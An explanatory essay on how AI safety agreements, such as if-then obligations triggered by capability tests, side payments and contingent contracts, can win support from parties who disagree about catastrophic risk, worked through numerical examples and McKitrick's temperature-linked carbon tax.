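# Agreement designs that secure AI safety contributions without shared risk estimates

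## Safety contributions and the disagreement over risk

In AI safety agreements, states or companies accept burdens or limits to make advanced AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. An agreement can be a treaty, a law, an industry pledge or a contract between two parties. Under it, a company may pay for extra testing, hold back a finished model or delay training the next one, and a state may forgo an economic or military lead. A *safety contribution* is a sacrifice of this kind, made by one state or company, that lowers the risk for everyone.

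The parties that would have to make these contributions disagree about how large the danger is. A *risk-optimist*, or optimist, thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, while a *risk-pessimist*, or pessimist, thinks one is fairly likely. The labels describe only a party's estimate of the danger. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. That makes him a pessimist in this sense, even though he also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

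### Who pays and who benefits

Anthropic offered two modest examples of a safety contribution in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day version itself and to delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects of both measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a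 figure Lifland thinks is slightly low. These estimates come from one group's model and are very uncertain, but they show that the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much safety it adds.

Anthropic cannot keep any resulting safety benefits to itself. If a dangerous capability arrives later, people in every country, including Anthropic's rivals, have longer to prepare. Other companies can also adopt published safety techniques without paying for the research. Anthropic bears the costs, and Amodei writes that it has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Economists call a shared benefit of this kind a public good, and a party that enjoys it while leaving the cost to others is *free-riding*.

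Even a company without rivals would have some reason to contribute too little, because most of the harm it can prevent would fall on other people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts named users and the general public as the most exposed to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch produces misaligned incentives.

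Amodei offers a partial answer to this pessimistic view. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. If so, gains in talent and reputation offset part of what a company gives up by contributing to safety, and competitors begin to match the contribution. But Amodei has a stake in this account and bases it on Anthropic's own hiring experience. It also works best for practices that rivals can copy without giving up much, which excludes a long delay.

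Rivalry makes the temptation stronger, because a party that holds back falls behind its rival as well as losing money. Theorists usually model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the version assumed by advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and both end up with 2.

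Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this table in order to reject it. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that victory may bring less dominance than advocates of racing expect. Once those losses enter the payoffs, racing may make sense only against an opponent who is certain to race, and a state can influence whether its opponent does. Their objection implies that which game the parties to an agreement are playing depends on how much weight they give to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects disaster from current methods, includes the same condition in passing. It states that developers racing toward superintelligence are stuck in a collective action problem "to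 the extent they are concerned with catastrophic risks". A developer without that concern does not face this problem, because it thinks racing is its best choice.

### Temptation and belief in numbers

A small example separates the two obstacles. Suppose each of two sides would lose 500 units of value in a catastrophe. The optimist would lose 10 units under a constraint that halves the chance of catastrophe. The optimist puts that chance at 1% and the pessimist at 20%, after allowing for anything the pessimist has already done on its own.

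The optimist estimates that the constraint cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That reduction is worth 0.5% of 500, or 2.5, which is less than 10, so the optimist refuses. The pessimist estimates that the same constraint cuts the chance from 20% to 10%, which is worth 50. In general, a party that puts the chance at *p* values the constraint at (*p*/2) × 500, or 250*p*. This exceeds 10 only when *p* is above 4%, so only a party with an estimate that high would accept the constraint for its own sake.

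The optimist refuses for a different reason than a free-rider would, though the two refusals look alike. To see the difference, suppose both sides have the same risk estimate, each loses 10 by adopting a constraint, and each constraint halves the remaining risk. The table gives one side's expected loss, including the loss from adopting its own constraint.

| Chance on which both agree | Neither side acts | Only this side acts | Only the other side acts | Both act |
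|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| 3% | 15 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 13.75 |
| 20% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 35 |

At a risk estimate of 3%, the sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each loses less by not acting, whatever the other does, but if both acted, each would lose 13.75 instead of 15. A binding promise that each will act if the other does, with inspections to catch cheating, solves the problem. At 20% no promise is necessary, since each side loses less by acting whatever the other does. At 1% a promise is useless because each side loses 11.25 if both act and only 5 if neither does. With these figures, the temptation to leave the work to the other side decides the outcome only for estimates between roughly 3% and 8%.

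The usual remedies for free-riding, such as reciprocity, verification and penalties for defectors, therefore would not persuade the optimist, who puts the risk at 1%. They assure a party that others will do their part in a bargain it already wants, and the optimist does not want this one. It would refuse even if it cared about the pessimist's losses as much as its own, because it estimates that the constraint would save the two sides only 5 in total.

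The example fixes the cost of the constraint at 10 and its effect at one half, but real parties dispute both. Amodei's risk estimate of 10% to 25% is far above the 4% line, yet Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Fear of losing to a rival makes restraint less attractive. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, and would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risk very small, and puts much less weight on an international deal. Two pessimists can therefore want quite different agreements, and a shared risk estimate would not resolve all their disagreements.

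### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026) quotes the statement in *Stop trusting the extinction math* to attack the habit of attaching such figures to guesses. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger's estimate applies if proper safeguards are missing, and that Hubinger considers the risk from current systems low.

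Two weeks later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). The two statements cover different dates, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But Huang also rejects longer-range estimates. He called the 10% to 20% estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, "not grounded on science" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton himself has described all such estimates, including his own, as a "wild guess". Scribner also notes that Huang's view of AI as a broad benefit to society matches that of President Trump, who continues to promote faster AI development in competition with China. The optimist in the example may therefore be a government, or the supplier of the chips that everyone else needs.

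Researchers disagree just as widely when they answer the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI has changed a great deal since that survey. A more recent panel of experts gave much lower estimates, with a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by the middle of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents these figures alongside Amodei's. The questions do not match exactly, but a break-even point of 4%, like the one in the example, would still fall well within the range of these answers,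 with many informed people on either side of it.

The gap nearly closes for smaller harms. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. People who disagree about the end of the world may still expect many of the same events leading up to it, and an agreement could build on those shared expectations.

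### Designs that do without a shared estimate

Parties that disagree about the risk can argue until their estimates converge, or they can write an agreement that each side accepts while keeping its own estimate. An *if-then obligation* is a duty that begins only if specified evidence appears, so an optimist who does not expect the evidence does not expect the duty to take effect. Sunset and review clauses impose the constraint now but limit what the optimist loses if the danger proves small. A sunset clause ends the constraint on a set date unless the parties renew it, and a review clause obliges them to reconsider it. Side payments leave the constraint unchanged and compensate the optimist with money, access or some other benefit. In the example, the optimist gains from accepting the agreement if the compensation is worth more than 7.5, and the pessimist could offer up to 50.

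Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In the primer's example, a developer whose model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction must prevent users from getting that help. Karnofsky wrote that adopting such commitments "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent". People who expect the capability soon would expect real protection soon, while people who expect it late or never would expect to pay for little beyond the tests. In November 2026, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a similar suggestion about limits on automated AI research. They argued that some of the dispute over such limits comes from different predictions about how much automation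 is possible, so concrete thresholds might let the camps compromise.

In the same sentence, Karnofsky says the parties do have to agree that certain situations would require certain protections if they arose. This requires less agreement than a shared risk estimate, but how much less depends on why the optimist is optimistic. Someone may put the risk at 1% because they think the dangerous capability will probably never exist, or because they think it is nearly certain to arrive but will almost certainly do no harm. The first optimist can sign up to a duty tied to the capability and expect to bear almost none of the burden, while the second expects to bear the full burden of 10 and has as much reason to refuse as before.

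## Contracts between parties with different probabilities

An if-then obligation is a kind of *contingent contract*, an agreement whose terms depend on an uncertain event to which the parties assign different probabilities. The parties write down what each will owe under each outcome, so they can stop arguing about what will happen. Companies do this when they tie a chief executive's pay to the share price.

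In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Jessie Jumpshot*, a teaching case from a 2011 negotiation course, an athlete bargains with a team. She has another offer worth $2.1 million, and the team is willing to spend up to $3.0 million on her. She thinks the team has a 60% chance of winning the title, while the team thinks it has a 10% chance. Each dollar of salary costs the team a dollar and brings her 95 cents, because her agent takes 5%. Each dollar of a bonus paid only if the team wins the title has an expected value of 60 cents to her and an expected cost of 10 cents to the team. If the team offers a $10 million bonus and no salary, she values the deal at $6 million, which is $3.9 million more than her other offer. The team expects to pay $1 million, which is $2 million below its limit.

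These two gains add up to $5.9 million, although the parties have only $0.9 million to divide, the difference between $3.0 million and $2.1 million. If they agreed on the team's chances, she would expect to receive the same amount the team expected to pay, and their gains would add up to $0.9 million. The other $5 million comes from their disagreement, and one side will be disappointed when the season ends.

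Negotiators do not always find such bargains. Kray, Lind and Thompson found in *It's a Bet!* (2005) that negotiators were less likely to make a contingent agreement when their concern for the relationship and their accountability for the result were out of balance.

### When the other side's acceptance is evidence

A homeowner who doubts a builder's deadline can offer a 5% bonus for finishing on time and charge a 5% penalty for delay. The example comes from the Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*. In it, Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor of business and law, warns that the builder may know more about the job than the homeowner, who may then pay a bonus for an on-time finish that was never in doubt. The terms a party proposes can also reveal what it expects. In a case from *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts*, a company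 offered an artist a royalty on each set of her designs that it sold, which suggested that it feared it would sell only a few.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same *priors*, the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence. He proved that if each knows the other's current estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

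A coin example illustrates the proof. Two people treat every possible weighting of the coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they compare estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but repeated exchanges will bring their estimates together.

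Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning to trade. They showed that private news gives traders no reason to trade again if they have already made every exchange that suited their needs and starting beliefs, and if they agree on how to interpret new evidence. In the paper's example, two people consider an even one-dollar bet after a signal that can take any value from 1 to 5. The true value is 3. The first person knows only that it is 3 or 4, the second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and each thinks their own chance of winning is two-thirds.

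Both would accept if they stopped there. But the second person can recognise a signal of 1 and would then refuse, because that signal favours the first. If the first person knew only that the signal was 1 or 2, the second person's acceptance would therefore show that it was 2. That signal favours the second person, so the first would refuse. By the same reasoning, the second person would refuse after learning that the signal was 4 or 5. Both accept only when the signal is 3, which gives them even chances. Each person's apparent advantage disappears once they consider why the other is willing to bet. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him.

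A bargain based purely on disagreement therefore needs a source of disagreement other than private information. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) name two in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. People may start from different priors or draw distorted conclusions from the evidence they see. In either case, learning the other side's estimate need not change anyone's mind.

Some of the disagreement over AI comes from private information, because a developer knows more about its unreleased models than a government does. If a developer readily accepts an obligation tied to a test, the government should ask whether the developer already knows that its next models will score too low to trigger it. But private information is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters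 and subject experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than 150 times, even though the two groups were working on the question together. Aumann thought that hearty disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against common priors, but not conclusive evidence, since they may still suspect each other of bias.

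Milgrom and Stokey's result applies only when the parties have no other gains left to share. A contract that also reduces a danger can benefit two parties even if they agree on every probability.

### What an if-then obligation is worth to each side

In the earlier numerical example, the optimist put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the pessimist put it at 20%. Each would lose 500 in a catastrophe, and a constraint that cost the optimist 10 would halve the chance. Now suppose the constraint begins only when a *trigger* fires. A trigger is an observable event or measurement that activates an if-then obligation. One example is a test in which a model guides novices through building a biological weapon. The optimist thinks the trigger has a 5% chance of firing, and the pessimist thinks 60%. Suppose also that a catastrophe can happen only after the trigger fires.

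The optimist's 1% chance of catastrophe then falls entirely within its 5% chance that the trigger fires. In 100 imagined futures, the trigger fires in five, and one of those five ends in catastrophe, so once the trigger has fired, the optimist must put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The constraint would cut that to 10%, which is worth 50 to the optimist. Subtracting the 10 it gives up by complying leaves a net gain of 40. On the day of signing, the optimist sees a 5% chance of that gain, so signing is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2. If it accepted the constraint at once, it would lose 7.5.

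The optimist expects the same protection from both versions, worth 2.5, but waiting for the trigger cuts its expected cost from 10 to 0.5. The pessimist gives up nothing by agreeing to wait. Its risk estimate after the trigger would be 20% divided by 60%, or one-third. Halving that risk is worth about 83, and a 60% chance of 83 is worth 50, the same as an immediate constraint. But this holds only if a constraint that starts late works as well as one that starts now, and if no danger bypasses the trigger. If half the danger could bypass it, the contract would be worth only 25 to the pessimist and 0.75 to the optimist.

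The optimist's gain of 2 is relative to never acting. A clear-headed optimist with an estimate of 20% would adopt the constraint even without a contract. Signing in advance adds more if the trigger would move the optimist's estimate only to roughly 3% to 8%, where each side is tempted to leave the work to the other. Signing early also gives both sides a reason to build the tests before they need them.

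Another optimist may also give the trigger a 5% chance of firing but consider it uninformative. If the trigger fired, this optimist would still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and would expect a net loss of 7.5 from complying. Signing therefore carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.375, and the optimist will sign for any outside benefit above that, such as a better reputation or access to a market. It also rejects the assumption that catastrophe can occur only after the trigger fires, because it thinks nearly all of the risk would arrive without that warning.

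The table compares these two optimists with two others. One thinks the trigger is almost certain to fire but expects no harm. The other shares the 0.12% estimate of the institute's sceptics and thinks the harm could occur only if the trigger fires.

| Optimist | Chance that the trigger fires | Chance of catastrophe after it fires | Gain from complying | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by the trigger | 5% | 20% | 40 | 2 |
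| Unmoved, thinks the trigger unlikely | 5% | 1% | −7.5 | −0.375 |
| Unmoved, thinks the trigger likely | 95% | 1% | −7.5 | −7.125 |
| Overall risk of 0.12% | 5% | 2.4% | −4 | −0.2 |

The earlier break-even point of 4% now applies to *q*, the chance of catastrophe after the trigger has fired, instead of to the overall risk. The pessimist puts *q* at 33% and the persuaded optimist puts it at 20%, although their overall estimates differ by a factor of 20. They do not need to agree on the overall risk, or even closely on *q*, as long as both would consider the danger large enough to justify the cost once the trigger had fired.

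The last row shows how strong the trigger must be to persuade a very sceptical party. A party with an overall estimate of 0.12% would want to comply only after a trigger that it gave less than a 3% chance of firing, because *q* would otherwise not exceed 4%. The parties could choose a more alarming event as the trigger, but it would probably come later and leave less time to act.

The pessimist cannot tell from a signature alone which kind of optimist has signed, but could ask for a conditional forecast, which is the optimist's estimate of the risk if the trigger has fired. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include such forecasts from participants on both sides, so negotiators would not have to invent the method. An optimist could still give a false answer to win the outside benefit, and one unmoved by the trigger has a strong motive to renege by refusing, delaying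 or redefining the obligation once the trigger has fired.

Real parties will not have such exact numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probability is not always the best tool. A party can still evaluate the contract using a range of estimates. If an optimist gives the trigger a 5% chance of firing but cannot say whether they would then put the risk at 1% or 20%, signing will bring them between a loss of 0.375 and a gain of 2.

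### Settling before the catastrophe

The athlete can collect her bonus after the season, but nobody could collect on a bet about a catastrophe that killed the parties or destroyed the courts and banks that enforce debts. The optimist's promise to pay the pessimist 500 in that event would cost the optimist nothing and be worth nothing to the pessimist. A fine due after the catastrophe would deter nobody for the same reason. The parties can still exchange money beforehand, and some proposals for side payments do this, with amounts that depend on the parties' beliefs.

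Brunnermeier and colleagues tell a story about a milder form of this problem. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson disagreed about whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Stiglitz put the chance at 90%, and Wilson put it at 10%. They bet $100 on it, but they could find out only by cutting the pillow open, so they agreed that the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to come out $35 ahead. With AI, waiting to see who is right would destroy something the parties cannot replace.

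The terms of an AI contract have to depend on signs that appear while the parties can still act, such as a test result or a smaller incident. A carbon tax tied to measured temperature works the same way, because warming can be measured before its worst effects arrive.

An earlier sign does not settle the original disagreement the way the end of a season does. Even the absence of a catastrophe would favour the optimist's view by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, since the optimist in the example gives that outcome a 99% chance and the pessimist gives it an 80% chance. The trigger is a better test. If it fired, it would favour the pessimist by 12 to 1, since the pessimist gave it a 60% chance and the optimist gave it 5%. An observer who started evenly divided between them would then put about 92% on the pessimist's view. If the trigger never fired, that would favour the optimist by about 2.4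 to 1.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Economists usually count a change as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it, a rule called the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015) objected in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which dates from 1997, that people may prefer the same thing for contradictory reasons. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want modern life to replace the old customs and expect the bridge to do that. The rest treasure the old customs and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and denies that it gives an outside observer any reason to build it. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, mentions another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

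The same objection seems to apply to an if-then obligation. The optimist signs partly because it expects the trigger not to fire, while the pessimist signs because it expects the trigger to fire. They cannot both be right about the probability. But unlike Mongin's citizens, the two sides share the aim of avoiding a catastrophe. Mongin's conclusion is also limited, because spurious unanimity obliges an observer neither to approve of the choice nor to oppose it.

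Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a way to separate pure bets from useful trades between people who disagree. They require that everyone involved prefers the deal, and also that everyone would still prefer it under at least one shared belief. In one of their examples, two people bet a dollar each on the price of oil. One puts the chance of a high price at two-thirds, and the other at one-third. The bet fails the second requirement because no single probability would let both expect to gain.

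Parties with different probabilities can make a deal that does not depend on their disagreement. For example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but is unwilling to risk her own money. An investor gives it a 30% chance and provides $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared her estimate.

The contract with the persuaded optimist resembles the start-up more than the oil bet. It is worth 2 to the optimist and 2.5 to the pessimist on the optimist's estimates, and 44 and 50 on the pessimist's. Both would therefore still sign if either adopted the other's estimates. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, which requires every party to prefer the deal according to every party's beliefs, and the contract also passes it. The optimist refuses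 an immediate constraint because its estimate is low, but it would accept the conditional one even on the pessimist's estimate.

The case is harder when the optimist is unmoved. Suppose the pessimist pays it 1 to sign. On the optimist's estimates, the pessimist gets protection worth only 0.125 and so loses 0.875, and the contract fails the stricter test. It passes the test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, because both sides would gain if they shared the pessimist's beliefs. But this pass means little, because the test allows any shared belief, including one that neither party holds. A burdensome restraint can therefore pass whenever someone can imagine a large enough danger. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, which is that a bet that fails their test will pass it if someone adds to the model a possible future in which the bet brings everyone eternal bliss. *No-betting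 Pareto under ambiguity*, a later paper by Gilboa and Samuelson on parties without firm probabilities, suggests that the test might also be too narrow.

Brunnermeier and colleagues propose another test, which adds up everyone's gains and losses under each party's beliefs and every mixture of them. The pillow bet fails under all of them because, whoever is right, $100 moves from one economist to the other and the pillow is ruined. The researchers then change the example so that Wilson thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow brings society a gain of $100. Cutting it open now has an expected benefit of $85 on Wilson's estimate and an expected cost of $35 on Stiglitz's, so the test is inconclusive.

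The contract with the unmoved optimist has the same structure. A catastrophe would cause the two sides a combined loss of 1,000, and a payment between them does not change their combined total. On the pessimist's estimates, the contract reduces their expected losses by 100 and costs 6, for a joint gain of 94. On the optimist's estimates, it reduces them by 0.25 and costs 0.5, for a joint loss of 0.25. Formally there is again no verdict, but the gain is far larger than the loss. An observer who gave the pessimist's view even a 0.3% chance of being correct would favour the contract. If the optimist thought the trigger 95% likely to fire, the joint loss on its estimates would be 4.75, and the observer would need to give the pessimist's view about a 5% chance.

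The reduction in danger gives such an observer a reason to approve of the contract that does not depend on the parties' unanimity. That reason is stronger when the catastrophe would also harm other people. The contradiction between the parties' reasons still matters in practice. Once the trigger had fired, the persuaded optimist and the pessimist would both want the constraint, but the unmoved optimist would want to escape it, and the pessimist could then lose the protection it had counted on when it signed.

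## A carbon tax tied to measured temperature

There is a fully worked proposal in climate policy for a contingent contract tied to an early sign of danger. Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist and a leading critic of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), proposed a carbon tax that would start low and then rise or fall with measured temperature. Sceptics, who expected little warming, would expect the tax to stay low, while people alarmed about the climate would expect it to climb steeply. Both groups could vote for the same law, each expecting it to produce the policy they wanted.

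### The updating formula

McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, named the proposal the T3 tax, after the tropical tropospheric temperature. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the part he chose lies within 20 degrees of the equator. The formula is

*tax* = 20 × *A*

where the tax is in US dollars per tonne of carbon and *A* is the temperature anomaly, the number of degrees Celsius by which this region is warmer than its average for 1979 to 1998. Two teams calculate the anomaly from satellite data, one at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and one at Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) in California. *A* is the mean of their figures over the previous three years, and the government would update the tax annually. In May 2007 UAH's figure was 0.18 and RSS's was 0.29, which gives a mean of 0.235 and a tax of $4.70. The government would return all the revenue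 by cutting other taxes, and it would set no limit on total emissions.

McKitrick read the IPCC as expecting greenhouse gases to warm this region by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees per decade. Sceptics could point out that it had warmed by only about 0.08 degrees over the previous decade. The table applies the formula to the fastest and slowest of these rates.

| Year | Tax if the region warms by 1.2 °C per decade | Tax if it warms by 0.08 °C per decade |
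|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $4.70 | $4.70 |
| 2017 | $28.70 | $6.30 |
| 2027 | $52.70 | $7.90 |
| 2050 | $107.90 | $11.58 |
| 2100 | $227.90 | $19.58 |

If the region cooled enough, the tax would fall to zero and could even become a subsidy for emissions. If the region warmed by 0.2 degrees per decade, the bottom of the IPCC's range, the tax would reach only about $42 per tonne of carbon by 2100. That equals about $11 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of the gas. The essay's use of the two units is inconsistent.

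The factor of 20 converts degrees into dollars, so it includes a judgement about how much harm each degree does. The formula would not give the policy they want to people who expect slow but very harmful warming. Someone who expects fast but harmless warming would expect to pay a high tax for nothing, and would refuse for the same reason as the unmoved optimist in the AI example.

McKitrick (2011), in *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*, gave the idea a formal basis by deriving a way to turn an observable quantity such as temperature into a good approximation of the ideal price on emissions, under stated assumptions. Wiskich (2019) notes that under the different assumptions of a climate-economy model by Golosov, Hassler, Krusell and Tsyvinski, the best tax does not depend on temperature.

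### A vote among people who disagree

*Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (McKitrick and Lee, 2017) models voters who have different expectations about warming and prefer different paths for the carbon price. In the model, a fixed policy loses support as voters' beliefs diverge. The updating rule wins a majority however much they diverge, because each voter expects the tax to follow the path they prefer.

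Suppose five voters want the tax to be $10, $12, $14, $16 and $18 in twenty years, and each will accept anything within $5 of their preferred figure. A fixed tax of $14 gets all five votes. If they want $2, $8, $14, $30 and $50 instead, it gets only one. Under a rule that ties the tax to measured temperature, each voter expects to get their own figure, so all five vote yes. This works only if the voters disagree about temperature alone. If they also disagreed about the charge per degree, no single formula would lead each of them to expect the tax they want.

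McKitrick and Lee also found that the rule is somewhat robust to strategic voting by dishonest people. McKitrick's essay describes these people as opponents of climate policy who claim to be sceptical but privately believe that warming is a crisis, and supporters who cite warming but want emission cuts for other reasons. Both groups would expect to lose under the tax, but could not give their real reasons for opposing it without abandoning their public positions.

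Some opponents openly reject a carbon tax for reasons unrelated to warming. In a debate on the blog MasterResource, Robert Bradley rejected any carbon price, even a penny per ton, because it would give the government a new source of revenue. Tying the tax to measured temperature would not address that objection.

No government appears to have adopted a temperature-linked carbon tax. McKitrick's own web page about the project lists academic papers, press coverage and a 2013 presentation at the House of Lords, but no adoption. McKitrick's paper from that presentation, *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, sets the demanding condition that the tax replace all other carbon regulations. In the foreword, the economist David Henderson concedes that no government showed any sign of relying even mainly on a uniform carbon dioxide tax. The lack of adoption is therefore weak evidence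 against the temperature link itself. The condition also makes the bargain worse for the alarmed side, which would give up existing rules for a tax that starts low.

### A low start already favours one side

In *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (2010), the economist Robert Murphy argued that the low starting rate undermines the compromise. Sceptics will sign only if the tax starts low, because otherwise they would pay heavily for years even if they turned out to be right. People who fear a catastrophe will accept a low start only if the tax then jumps at the first sign of warming. Murphy doubted that any formula could satisfy honest people on both sides.

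To make the point, he invented a mirror-image tax. It would start at $100 per ton and fall by a set amount for every 1% by which measured temperatures lagged behind the climate models' forecasts. This tax would also respond to evidence, and people who thought the models exaggerated would expect it to fall, but the two designs would produce very different policies for a long time. McKitrick's tax would take about 40 years to reach $100 even if temperatures rose 1.2 degrees per decade, and more than 200 years if they rose 0.2 degrees per decade.

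McKitrick replied that every policy has to start from some uncertain estimate of the harm, and that his would at least tend to move in the right direction afterwards. He defends the low starting rate by saying that most serious studies put the damage per tonne at a low figure. That is a fair defence for anyone who trusts those studies, but the alarmed side does not, so the starting rate brings back part of the dispute that the formula was meant to avoid. McKitrick, whose preferred carbon tax is zero, also wrote that he expected the tax to start low and taper off, which made it "a near approximation to doing nothing".

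An if-then obligation that imposes nothing until its trigger is met also favors the optimist. But adding a moderate burden from the first day would bring back the optimist's original objection.

### Noise and the choice of thermometer

Temperatures also change for reasons unrelated to emissions. *October 2026 Temperature Update* (Rohde, 2026) reports the warmest October on record, during a record-strength El Niño. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, heats the air that McKitrick wanted to measure. The tax would rise after such an event and fall back later, even if the underlying trend had not changed.

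McKitrick proposes averaging the readings over 12 to 36 months, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Willis Eschenbach calculated in the comments on Climate Audit's *The T3 Tax* (2007) that the tax would have been $6.00 in April 2005 and $4.69 in May 2007. That fall of $1.31 in about two years is nearly as large as the $1.60 rise that sceptics expected over a decade.

A steeper formula would satisfy the alarmed side sooner, but it would magnify the noise. The economist Alex Tabarrok suggested letting the tax rise faster as the evidence grew stronger. Murphy objected that a brief natural spike could impose a large and needless cost, while a five-year natural cool spell could hide real warming and keep the tax far too low. If the formula were 20 times as steep, the same change in the averaged index between 2005 and 2007 would have moved the tax by about $26. Averaging over a longer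 period would make the tax steadier but slower to respond.

People who accept the principle can still disagree about which measurement to use. McKitrick chose the temperature of the tropical troposphere because climate models predicted that greenhouse gases would warm it early and strongly, and that other influences would affect it less. When he presented the idea at the House of Lords, the climate campaigner Bryony Worthington proposed Arctic ice instead, and Chris Rapley, a former head of the British Antarctic Survey, proposed the heat content of the oceans. According to The Register's *Hitch climate tax to the ACTUAL CLIMATE, says top economist* (2013), McKitrick replied that the Arctic was too small and too noisy, and the oceans too slow.

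These are reasonable technical answers, but McKitrick knew how the tropical troposphere had been warming when he chose it. He pointed out in his 2007 essay that it had warmed less than the models predicted and, in most datasets, less than the surface below it. If the models were wrong about how heat spreads upwards but right about the surface, where people live, the tax would stay too low. Both camps could already guess which index would favour them, so choosing one reopened the argument about who was right.

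The tax also depends on the choice of dataset. In May 2007, it would have been $3.60 using UAH's figure alone and $5.80 using RSS's alone. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that no temperature series was good enough to support the policy. McKitrick replied that governments should then improve the data before imposing any policy. Under that rule, poor measurement always favours the sceptics.

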